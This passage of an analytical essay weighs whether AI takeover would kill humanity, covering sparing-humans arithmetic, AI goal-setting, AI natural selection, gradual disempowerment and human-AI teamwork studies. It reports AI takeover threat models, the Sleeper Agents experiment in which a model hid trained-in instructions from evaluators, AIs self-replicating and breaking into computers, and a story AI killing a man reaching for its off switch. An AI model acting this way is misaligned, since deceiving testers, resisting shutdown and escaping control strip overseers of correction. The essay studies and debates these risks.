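The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares in the comments on the post. He accepts that killing people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict. But he estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation of machines could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argues that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

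If so, the more capable the machine, the less reason it has to kill people as a precaution. This motive is most dangerous in a machine that is only just able to win. The machine in Brown's story, which kills a man for reaching for its switch, must have had gentler ways to stop him. A machine of unbounded capability would have even less need to kill anyone for its own safety, which is the opposite of what one would expect from (4).

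### The sunlight calculation

The resource motive depends on what it would cost to spare people, and Yudkowsky works this out for sunlight. Imagine a machine that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson swarm or Dyson sphere. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun:

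πr² / 4πd² = (r/d)² / 4

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same share of his 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and Arnault won't send you 77 dollars just because he is rich.

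Arnault might spend 77 dollars on something he wanted, but Yudkowsky's point is that this depends almost entirely on his wanting it. A machine that cared about people wouldn't need vast resources to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but still only part of what Earth receives. If the machine didn't care about people at all, its wealth of resources would give it no reason to let that sunlight reach Earth.

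How much sunlight the machine would actually lose by sparing Earth depends on the engineering. Collectors orbit the Sun, and Earth moves too, so the simplest way to keep Earth lit would be to leave a whole ring of the swarm empty. If the Sun were a single point, a ring at Mercury's distance would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the swarm. But the Sun is wide, and keeping all of it visible from Earth would require a ring of about 0.7%, unless collectors further out caught the light that missed Earth. Collectors that could steer out of the way would lose less light but be harder to build. None of these losses is large, though some are millions of times Yudkowsky's figure.

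Christiano accepts that an AI might kill people, but he doubts Soares's explanation because the AI would gain so little. He guesses that killing people would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and most human societies would spend far more on protecting nature, sparing strangers or respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. Christiano thinks most minds with messy preferences would have at least a slight preference about people, especially about the civilisation that made them.

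A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that a machine that cares slightly about people might still devote no resources to them. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Suppose a machine could settle a billion galaxies but would have to give up one of them to spare Earth. If every galaxy is worth the same to it, it will spare Earth only if it values people more than a whole galaxy, no matter how many others it has. But if its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies, the billionth galaxy adds only about a billionth as much as the second did, so a tiny regard for people is enough for it to spare Earth.

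Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, replies that by "slight regard" he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources. He thinks such a motive is fairly natural, because even people who try to maximise the good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. The commenter thinks the motive is natural in humans but not in machines trained to maximise a reward. Nobody has evidence that settles this, because no existing machine has faced a choice between sparing humanity and gaining resources on that scale.

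An AI that cared slightly about people could still kill them. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he compares this to people who preserve nature and would also like to change it, perhaps by ending the suffering of wild animals. A machine might similarly kill people and replace them with an improved version.

### When sparing people is expensive

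The sunlight calculation applies to a machine that already controls a solar system. Early on, nearly everything a machine can reach is on Earth, so leaving people their farmland, rivers and power stations might mean giving up a large part of what it could have.

Other dangers would probably come before the loss of sunlight. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe how a civilisation could take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the next round of mining, so the work speeds up and finishes in 31 years. Sunlight on Earth would hardly change for the first 27 years, fall by a few per cent in the next, and almost disappear by the end unless the builders left a gap. By then they would have vast resources, and leaving a gap would reduce their output by only a tiny fraction.

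The factories on Earth could do harm much sooner. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees. That would take roughly a hundred times the energy people use today, but an industry that began at today's level and doubled every year would reach that level in about seven years. After ten years the warming would be 7 degrees or more, and after thirteen it would be over 40. Christiano therefore thinks machines are much more likely to wreck the climate through rapid industrial growth than to kill people by blocking the Sun.

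The machines could keep Earth habitable by growing more slowly there or by moving their industry into space. Christiano guesses that this would delay them by something closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and that the machines would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach.

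Delay would matter more to an impatient machine. If it values everything 5% less for each year of delay, it would lose about 0.4% of the total by waiting a month, roughly four million times a billionth. Commenters on *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* accept that high discount rates could matter for this reason, and one suggests training AI to be patient. Greenblatt notes that impatient machines would also have less reason to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they won.

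Competition could have the same effect as impatience. A lead of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources that machines can reach, but it might decide which machine gets them. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems. Soares doubts that such conflicts would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

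A patient machine without serious rivals would therefore give up little by sparing people, while one in a race might give up a lot. A machine of unlimited capability seems closer to the first case, unless there are several of them.

Greenblatt estimates these risks in notes he calls "low-effort" and very speculative. He supposes that AIs with goals their developers didn't intend have seized effectively all power. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and, if they do, an 80% chance that it would be enough. Together these give about a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone. He adds about 4 points for AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 for the violence of the takeover. His total is roughly a 25% chance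 of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average.

Others start from the same considerations and reach very different estimates. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at only 10–15%. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, though they say the book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty. Christiano puts the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at about 50%, and adds that the risk would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

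These are guesses about an event that has never happened, and I would not put much weight on the difference between 15% and 25%. But even someone who expects a machine's slight regard for people to save most of them still thinks a takeover would be a disaster, because the survivors would have no control over their future.

### Setting a machine's goals

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with goals nobody intended would probably be deadly, because most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people. That may be true of most possible goals, but most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses either, and builders still produce houses because they don't arrange bricks at random. The danger depends on how much control developers have over the machine's goals.

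Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers have very little control over what an AI system tries to achieve, because they grow these systems instead of designing them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that a system starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. After each training example, an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the correct answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions the system gives intelligent answers, but no engineer has written down what it is trying to achieve.

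Training can go wrong in two ways. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Or they may reward the right thing and still get a system with another goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves, so it collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. MIRI considers the second problem more basic and compares it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to eat junk food.

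Thorstad replies that these failures come mostly from very simple systems and are far too mild to support predicting extinction. A machine that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have turned into a goal, whereas a language model learns about honesty and harm from human writing before developers start to shape its behaviour.

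However, knowing what people value is different from valuing it. MIRI points out that an AI can give the approved answers on an ethics test without having human values, and GPT-4o's refusal was only an answer to a hypothetical question. Better evidence comes from experiments that change how a model is trained and then observe what it does.

MIRI cites one such experiment, which a team at Anthropic described in the paper "Sleeper Agents" in January 2024. The team gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them secret when evaluators tested it and tried, not very competently, to work out when lying to the evaluators would make its release more likely.

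The experiment shows that a model can hide an aim from the people testing it. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden aims, because the team put the instructions there on purpose. Still, developers who can't reliably tell what a model is aiming at can't be sure they have given it the goals they intended. That is enough to support the fourth premise as it stands, but not the stronger claim that developers have no influence over a model's goals.

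It is unclear how far evidence from existing models applies to a machine of unbounded capability. Developers can study current models, find faults and retrain them. MIRI argues that some problems will appear only once a system is powerful enough to be dangerous, so developers would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. It compares testing a weaker system to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

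People disagree a lot about whether there would be only one attempt. *Why They Disagree* compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable but differ on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures appearing along the way. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. That standard may be too strict, since a machine with mostly good goals might help fix its own faults. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle how hard alignment is or what happens before the first superhuman system.

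If people would survive as long as a machine cared about them slightly, developers might not have to get its goals exactly right. Soares thinks this helps very little, because making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit about people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. Thorstad is more hopeful, because he expects capable systems to pick up wrong goals less often as they meet a broader range of situations. But the machine would have to keep caring about people when it could take everything, and no developer can safely rehearse that situation.

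## How people could be displaced without being attacked

People could also die out without anyone, human or machine, deciding to get rid of them, which would be a version of (4). One argument for this comes from biology and treats AI as a competitor for the things people live on. Another is that the economy, government and culture might stop meeting human needs once they no longer depend on people.

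### Competitive exclusion

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species whose numbers are limited by the same resource can't both persist indefinitely in stable numbers. Even a slight advantage eventually lets one species take over, and the other either dies out or shifts to living on something else. Biologists often call the principle Gause's law, after Georgii Gause, who experimented with single-celled animals called *Paramecium* in the 1930s. When Gause fed two species of *Paramecium* on the same bacteria, one died out. When he paired the species that had died out with a third, which fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

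One species can displace another without attacking it. If one kind of plankton can maintain its numbers with 2 units of phosphate in each litre of water and another needs 5, the first multiplies until only 2 units are left, and at that level the second dies faster than it reproduces. The species that can survive on the least wins, and it may not be the faster or cleverer one. In a market, by contrast, scarce land and energy go to whoever will pay the most, and a more productive user can usually pay more.

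Unequal competitors can coexist if different resources limit their growth. More generally, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the other's, so that whichever becomes rare can recover. The greater one species' advantage, the more their needs must differ for them to coexist.

People and machines have different needs, such as vitamins and silicon, but both need energy and room for the equipment that collects it. One could therefore exclude the other if energy or room became scarce enough to limit both. The competitive exclusion principle also assumes that populations grow until they run short of something. People in rich countries no longer do that, and machines would do it only if people or the machines themselves kept building more.

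### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks evolution will produce machines that expand in this way. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions don't mention genes, so products can meet them too. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft replaced it with one built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. AI systems also seem to meet the conditions, because companies build different ones, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds.

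Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. One of his examples compares an AI instructed not to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second can also profit from breaking the law undetected, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that a company's daily operations have come to depend on will outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if nobody planned the dependence.

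A small advantage is enough for a trait to become common if there are many generations. Suppose one AI in a thousand has a selfish trait, and AIs with the trait multiply by 5% more per generation than the others. They will make up half the population after about 142 generations. That takes almost twelve years if a generation lasts a month, and less than five months if it lasts a day.

Hendrycks also argues that most of the reasons animals help one another would not lead AIs to help people. Animals return favours that are worth having, but people rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them, and AIs might likewise gain little from people. Animals help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Cooperation can help a group beat less cooperative groups, but a group of AIs would gain from including people only if the people added something.

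People who were no longer needed would therefore lose one protection, but Hendrycks proposes several others, including better training objectives, limits built into the systems, and institutions that restrain selfish AIs.

### Who does the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders got rid of dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and so produced many gentle and obedient breeds. Undirected selection tends to produce selfish animals, but when people control which animals reproduce, the result depends on what those people want. At present people decide which AI systems to develop, approve and sell, and GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

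Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They also deny that commercial competition has to make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and regulators and courts punish them. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it much less well.

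The objection is right about selection, but what buyers want may not be good for everyone else. An airline loses along with its passengers when a plane crashes, but a company whose AI breaks the law without getting caught may gain from it, and such an AI suits the company perfectly well. Boudry and Friederich grant that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI. So protection has to come largely from laws, which somebody has to enforce against companies that would profit from breaking them.

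Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it escaped human control and reproduced by itself. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without them. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) suggests how bad an ecosystem scenario could be. The replicators that best survive attempts to destroy them go on to multiply, and after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

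Boudry thinks this is further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that even breeding can go wrong, because testers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. These findings are serious, but copying alone is not enough for evolution. As Boudry and Friederich note, most computer viruses also copy themselves, but the copies don't vary, so selection can't favour some over others. An AI that could rewrite its copies could produce that variation.

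In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, scientists call for "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be very hard to achieve for software that people can download. Rana and Singh (2026) argue, more practically, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable test for when a system has become able to evolve.

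Natural selection matters least for an AI of unlimited capability. If there is only one such AI, there are no variants to select between. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that a superintelligence would leave its development to such a clumsy process when it could design its successors deliberately. Hendrycks's argument applies much better to many competing AIs, which is what he expects.

### A shrinking share of a growing economy

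Competition between companies can push people to the margins even if no AI is selfish. Suppose AI-run firms start with 1% of the economy and always grow faster than the rest by a fixed number of percentage points a year. If s is their share of the economy, s₀ is their share at the start, g is their lead in growth and t is the number of years, then with continuous compounding

s / (1 − s) = s₀ / (1 − s₀) × e^(gt)

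| Lead in growth | Years to reach half the economy | Years to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 46 | 92 |
| 50 points a year | 9 | 18 |

With a lead of 10 points, the AI firms would still have only about 7% of the economy after 20 years, and people might reasonably think not much was happening.

None of this makes anyone poorer. If the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year, it will be more than six times as large after 92 years, even though its share of the total will have fallen from 99% to 1%. The AI-run part will have grown more than 60,000-fold, unless something stops its growth first.

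People are in danger only if they have to bid against the AI firms for something scarce that they need. Suppose the price of land rises in step with the whole economy, about 620-fold in those 92 years, while incomes outside the AI firms rise about sixfold. Tenants who used to spend 1% of their income on the land that grows their food would then have to spend 99%, and a year later they couldn't afford it. They could starve in an economy far richer than today's, even though nobody was hostile to them.

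This result depends on the price of land. If the AI firms built mainly in deserts or in space, farmland might stay cheap, and people who owned farmland could eat what they grew or sell it for a fortune. Energy could cause the same problem. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports Müller and colleagues' warning that AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive.

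A government could prevent this by reserving enough land and power for people, which would be easy in such a rich economy. But governments might no longer have much reason to do so.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people's work and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society without that work and cooperation. As AI replaces people's work, these systems stop needing people, and people's votes and purchases lose much of their influence.

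Most people can buy things because they earn money by working. If wages fall far enough and nothing replaces them, companies will produce less for people and more for whoever has the money, which might increasingly mean other AI-run companies. A firm that wants to keep people in charge will be slower than its rivals and may go out of business. Even before a job is automated, few people will spend years training for it if they expect a machine to take it.

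States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing armies had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Rulers have also had to worry that soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. An army of machines might never refuse, and an AI-run police force might identify the organisers of a protest before it began. If most tax came from AI companies, a government could neglect its citizens' education and health without losing much revenue.

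Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil or gas revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports only part of their argument. Qatar's citizens can't vote out their ruler, but they pay no income tax and are among the richest people in the world. Most of Qatar's workers are migrants, who live much worse even though the country badly needs their labour. So governments have other reasons to look after people besides needing them, and need may not be the main reason. But Qatar's rulers are human and still need some people's loyalty, while a government with an obedient machine army might not need anyone's.

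Culture has also depended on people, because stories, customs and beliefs have lasted only if somebody passed them on. An ideology that killed all its followers would have died with them. Once AI systems can also create and spread ideas, a belief could flourish even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the data for training later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this did little harm, but it shows a pattern of behaviour spreading from one AI to another through text that people posted.

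Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to correct one another, because repairing one can put more strain on another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, it gains power over them just as it stops depending on their taxes. If it protects people from AI propaganda, it gains more control over what they hear. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier.

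This account of how people could become powerless is convincing, but it doesn't show that they would die. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. Only the second threatens their survival. It could happen if AI firms outbid people for land and energy, or if supply chains for human goods collapsed because so little money depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal judgement is that there is a 50% chance people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or war.

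Kulveit and colleagues also mention Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital won't keep people in power, since English landowners lost power to industrialists. But the landowners mostly survived as a comfortable class with less influence, which is relative disempowerment. They kept their land because the law still recognised it as theirs.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic pathway as a flowchart. Capable AI is widely adopted, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Most of the paper's remedies apply towards the end of this chain, such as making sure that people's needs are met. That seems right, since many people already live on something other than wages.

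### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but Jedlička finds none in their account that would counteract it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin a sound one by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause strikes, bans or conflict before the AI arrives. Jedlička calls such a disruption a "social singularity".

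The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture would make coordination difficult. But Jedlička is right that a steady, unopposed decline is only one possible future, and perhaps not a very likely one. Opposition doesn't guarantee a good result, because a conflict might lead governments to adopt military AI faster. People who wait to resist until they are redundant will also have lost one of their best means of doing so, since a strike works when employers need the strikers.

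Another objection is that aligned AI would protect people. If everyone had an AI that understood their interests and was as capable as any company's, it could negotiate for them, watch the government and warn them before they gave up anything important. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing "AI delegates" of roughly this kind, but they don't think aligning each AI with its own user is enough.

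Each AI can give good advice and the overall result can still be bad. Suppose an AI-run shop sells food at half the price of a shop that employs people. Your AI correctly advises you to buy the cheaper food, because your purchase won't decide whether the other shop survives. Everyone else gets the same advice, and the other shop closes. Companies and governments will also have AIs that are loyal to them. And an AI can bargain only with what its user has, much as an excellent lawyer can do little for a client with no rights.

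Still, besides advising people one at a time, very capable delegates could notice the pattern, propose an agreement that left everyone better off, and help enforce it. People often fail to cooperate because agreements are hard to negotiate and monitor, and a highly capable AI should be good at both. So gradual disempowerment seems most likely with many fairly capable AIs that each serve a different master. The argument fits the extreme claim less well, because a single machine of unbounded capability that was aligned with people in general would foresee the problem and could prevent it.

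The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks people should not rely on getting that kind of machine. In his view, superhuman AI would absorb power instead of giving it to anyone, and would be a "replacement species" even if it treated people well. But he insists that displacement is a choice. He proposes legal limits on the compute used to train and run AI, which he thinks governments could enforce because only a few companies make the specialised chips. Getting rival countries to agree would be hard, but the proposal at least shows that displacement is not inevitable.

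### People who expect to hand over control

Some people who build AI expect humanity to give up control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation in San Francisco with a developer at one of the big AI labs, who thought that once superintelligence existed, a "(hopefully benevolent) AI God", in Teslo's words, would rule everyone permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone died. After three weeks of living in the city, Teslo had found that many people there regard such a "handover" as one of the better outcomes.

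Teslo finds this alarming. She asks how anyone could verify that such an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. She warns that the developers' belief "guarantees nothing", because people who work closely with a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

One unnamed developer's opinion is very weak evidence about the future, but it is better evidence of what some developers believe, which is rather worrying. People who think that humanity can't avoid losing control have less reason to look for ways to keep it, so the belief could help to cause the loss. But the developer was describing a future in which people are powerless and still alive. He saw extinction as a separate danger, and did not suggest that a benevolent ruler would let people die because it had no use for them.

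## Whether people add anything by working or merging with a stronger machine

The first form of the cooperative reply holds that people working with a stronger machine still improve its results, so they are not redundant and (3) is false. Testing this requires comparing the team with the machine alone. Comparing the team with the person alone shows only whether the machine helps the person. A calculator, for example, improves almost anyone's arithmetic, but the person using it doesn't make it more accurate.

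A person can improve a stronger machine's results only if they know something the machine doesn't and can tell when to overrule it, and the second is usually harder.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 80% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person does no better or worse on the questions the machine gets wrong. Out of 10,000 questions, the results would be:

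| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 7,920 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 1,980 | 20 |

They disagree on 2,060 questions, and the person is right on 80 of those, or about 4%.

The person correctly answers those 80 questions, which the machine gets wrong. If somebody could always tell which of the two was right, the team would score 99.8%. But overruling the machine at every disagreement would lower the team's score to 80%, so a person who can't tell the 80 questions from the 1,980 that only the machine gets right does best to accept the machine's answers.

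A feeling of certainty might separate the 80 cases where the person is right from the 1,980 where they are wrong. Suppose they feel sure in 40 of the 80. Overruling the machine whenever they feel sure then helps only if they feel sure in fewer than 40 of the 1,980, or about 2%. Few people are that good at noticing their own mistakes.

If m is the machine's accuracy and p is the person's, the share of disagreements in which the person is right is

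p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + m(1 − p)]

If the person is still right 80% of the time, the share falls to 0.4% with a machine that is right 99.9% of the time, and to 0.04% with one that is right 99.99% of the time. It tends to zero as the machine approaches perfection.

Having different weaknesses from the machine helps less than one might expect. If the person in the example got all 100 of the machine's mistakes right and still scored 80% overall, they would be right in only 4.8% of disagreements. If they got only half of them right, they would be right in 2.5%. The lower figure may be more realistic, because the same questions tend to be hard for people and machines alike. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared predictions by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors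 that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general condition. Suppose the machine is more accurate than the person, and the team always accepts an answer on which they agree. The team is then more accurate than either member alone if and only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person's answer prevails over the machine's. If the person in the example overruled the machine at random, the machine would be wrong in 4% of those cases.

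No fixed formula can replace this judgement. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers two forecasters whose probabilities are reliable, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any formula that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no will sometimes do worse than the weaker forecaster, unless it nearly always follows the same forecaster. The theorem points to one safe arrangement, in which one forecaster steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors.

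A machine of unbounded capability would make no errors that people could correct. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a team can't beat both its members if one is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. The proof assumes that the team's error rate on each kind of case lies somewhere between its members' rates. One kind of case is where a person confidently disagrees with the machine. If the machine is at least as likely as the person to be right even then, overruling it never improves accuracy on average. People could still contribute information that the machine has no access to, such as their own wishes, but not better judgement.

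The arithmetic therefore shows that people would add nothing by working with a machine of unlimited capability. How long they can keep helping machines that are better than they are overall, but not at everything, is still an open question.

### Chess

Chess has the longest record of such help. In 1998, five years after Vinge called for teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. With computers doing the calculation for both sides, Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

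In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were not especially strong players, but were very good at deciding which positions their computers should examine more deeply. Players called such teams centaurs, and for some years the best of them were stronger than the best programs alone. One reason was that the programs had predictable weaknesses. For example, they often misjudged blocked positions where neither side could make progress, and a good player could see the problem at a glance.

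Chess programs kept improving, and during the 2010s their human partners gradually stopped adding anything. By then, a person who changed the program's move was more likely to make it worse than better. Nobody can date this exactly, because human-machine teams rarely played against programs alone with equal hardware and time. But people seem to have remained useful for about a decade after the programs overtook the best human players, which is too short a time to matter to humanity's fate.

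### What experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) is the largest review of teamwork between people and AI. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than the people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two members working alone. Someone who cared only about the measured result should usually have used just the better member.

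The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the teams beat both members, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the teams fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single experiment, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
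| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to know which of the AI's judgments to reject. The worked example adds another reason, that a stronger machine is right in more of the disagreements.

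Many of the experiments also showed people an explanation of the AI's answer or a measure of its confidence. These are meant partly to help people decide when to overrule the AI, but neither made a significant difference. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, looked more promising than decisions. Teams gained 0.19 standard deviations on creative tasks, but with only 34 measurements this could be chance.

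*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that these experiments mostly tested older systems that sort things into categories, so the averages may not hold for current AI. Language models can discuss a disagreement, which might help people find out who is right, but they can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

### When doctors overrule

Campagner and colleagues checked their condition against seven medical datasets. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often doctors were right when they kept an answer that differed from the AI's.

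| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Right when they overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

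The teams beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in exactly the three cases where the last column is above 50%. Those were also the three where the doctors alone were better than the AI, which is the same split that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

In the other four cases, the doctors would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time. Campagner and colleagues call these cases a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. But by the researchers' own counts, the doctors kept their answer in at least two-thirds of the disagreements in all four cases, and in 87% of them in the knee study. This suggests that they too often overruled the AI when it was right, rather than that they were reluctant to correct it.

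Five of the seven studies simulated the AI, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a real system. The results of both studies with a real AI, on spinal X-rays and growths in the bowel, favoured the team.

### Breast screening

In the best-known recent trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, studied nearly 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan in the usual way. For the other half, an AI system decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. Because at least one radiologist read every scan, the trial doesn't show whether radiologists add anything to what the AI could do alone, although people often cite it as a success for teamwork.

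Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women instead of 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial shows that radiologists do better with AI. It can't show whether their involvement helped the AI do better than it would have done alone, because no group in the trial had its scans read only by the AI.

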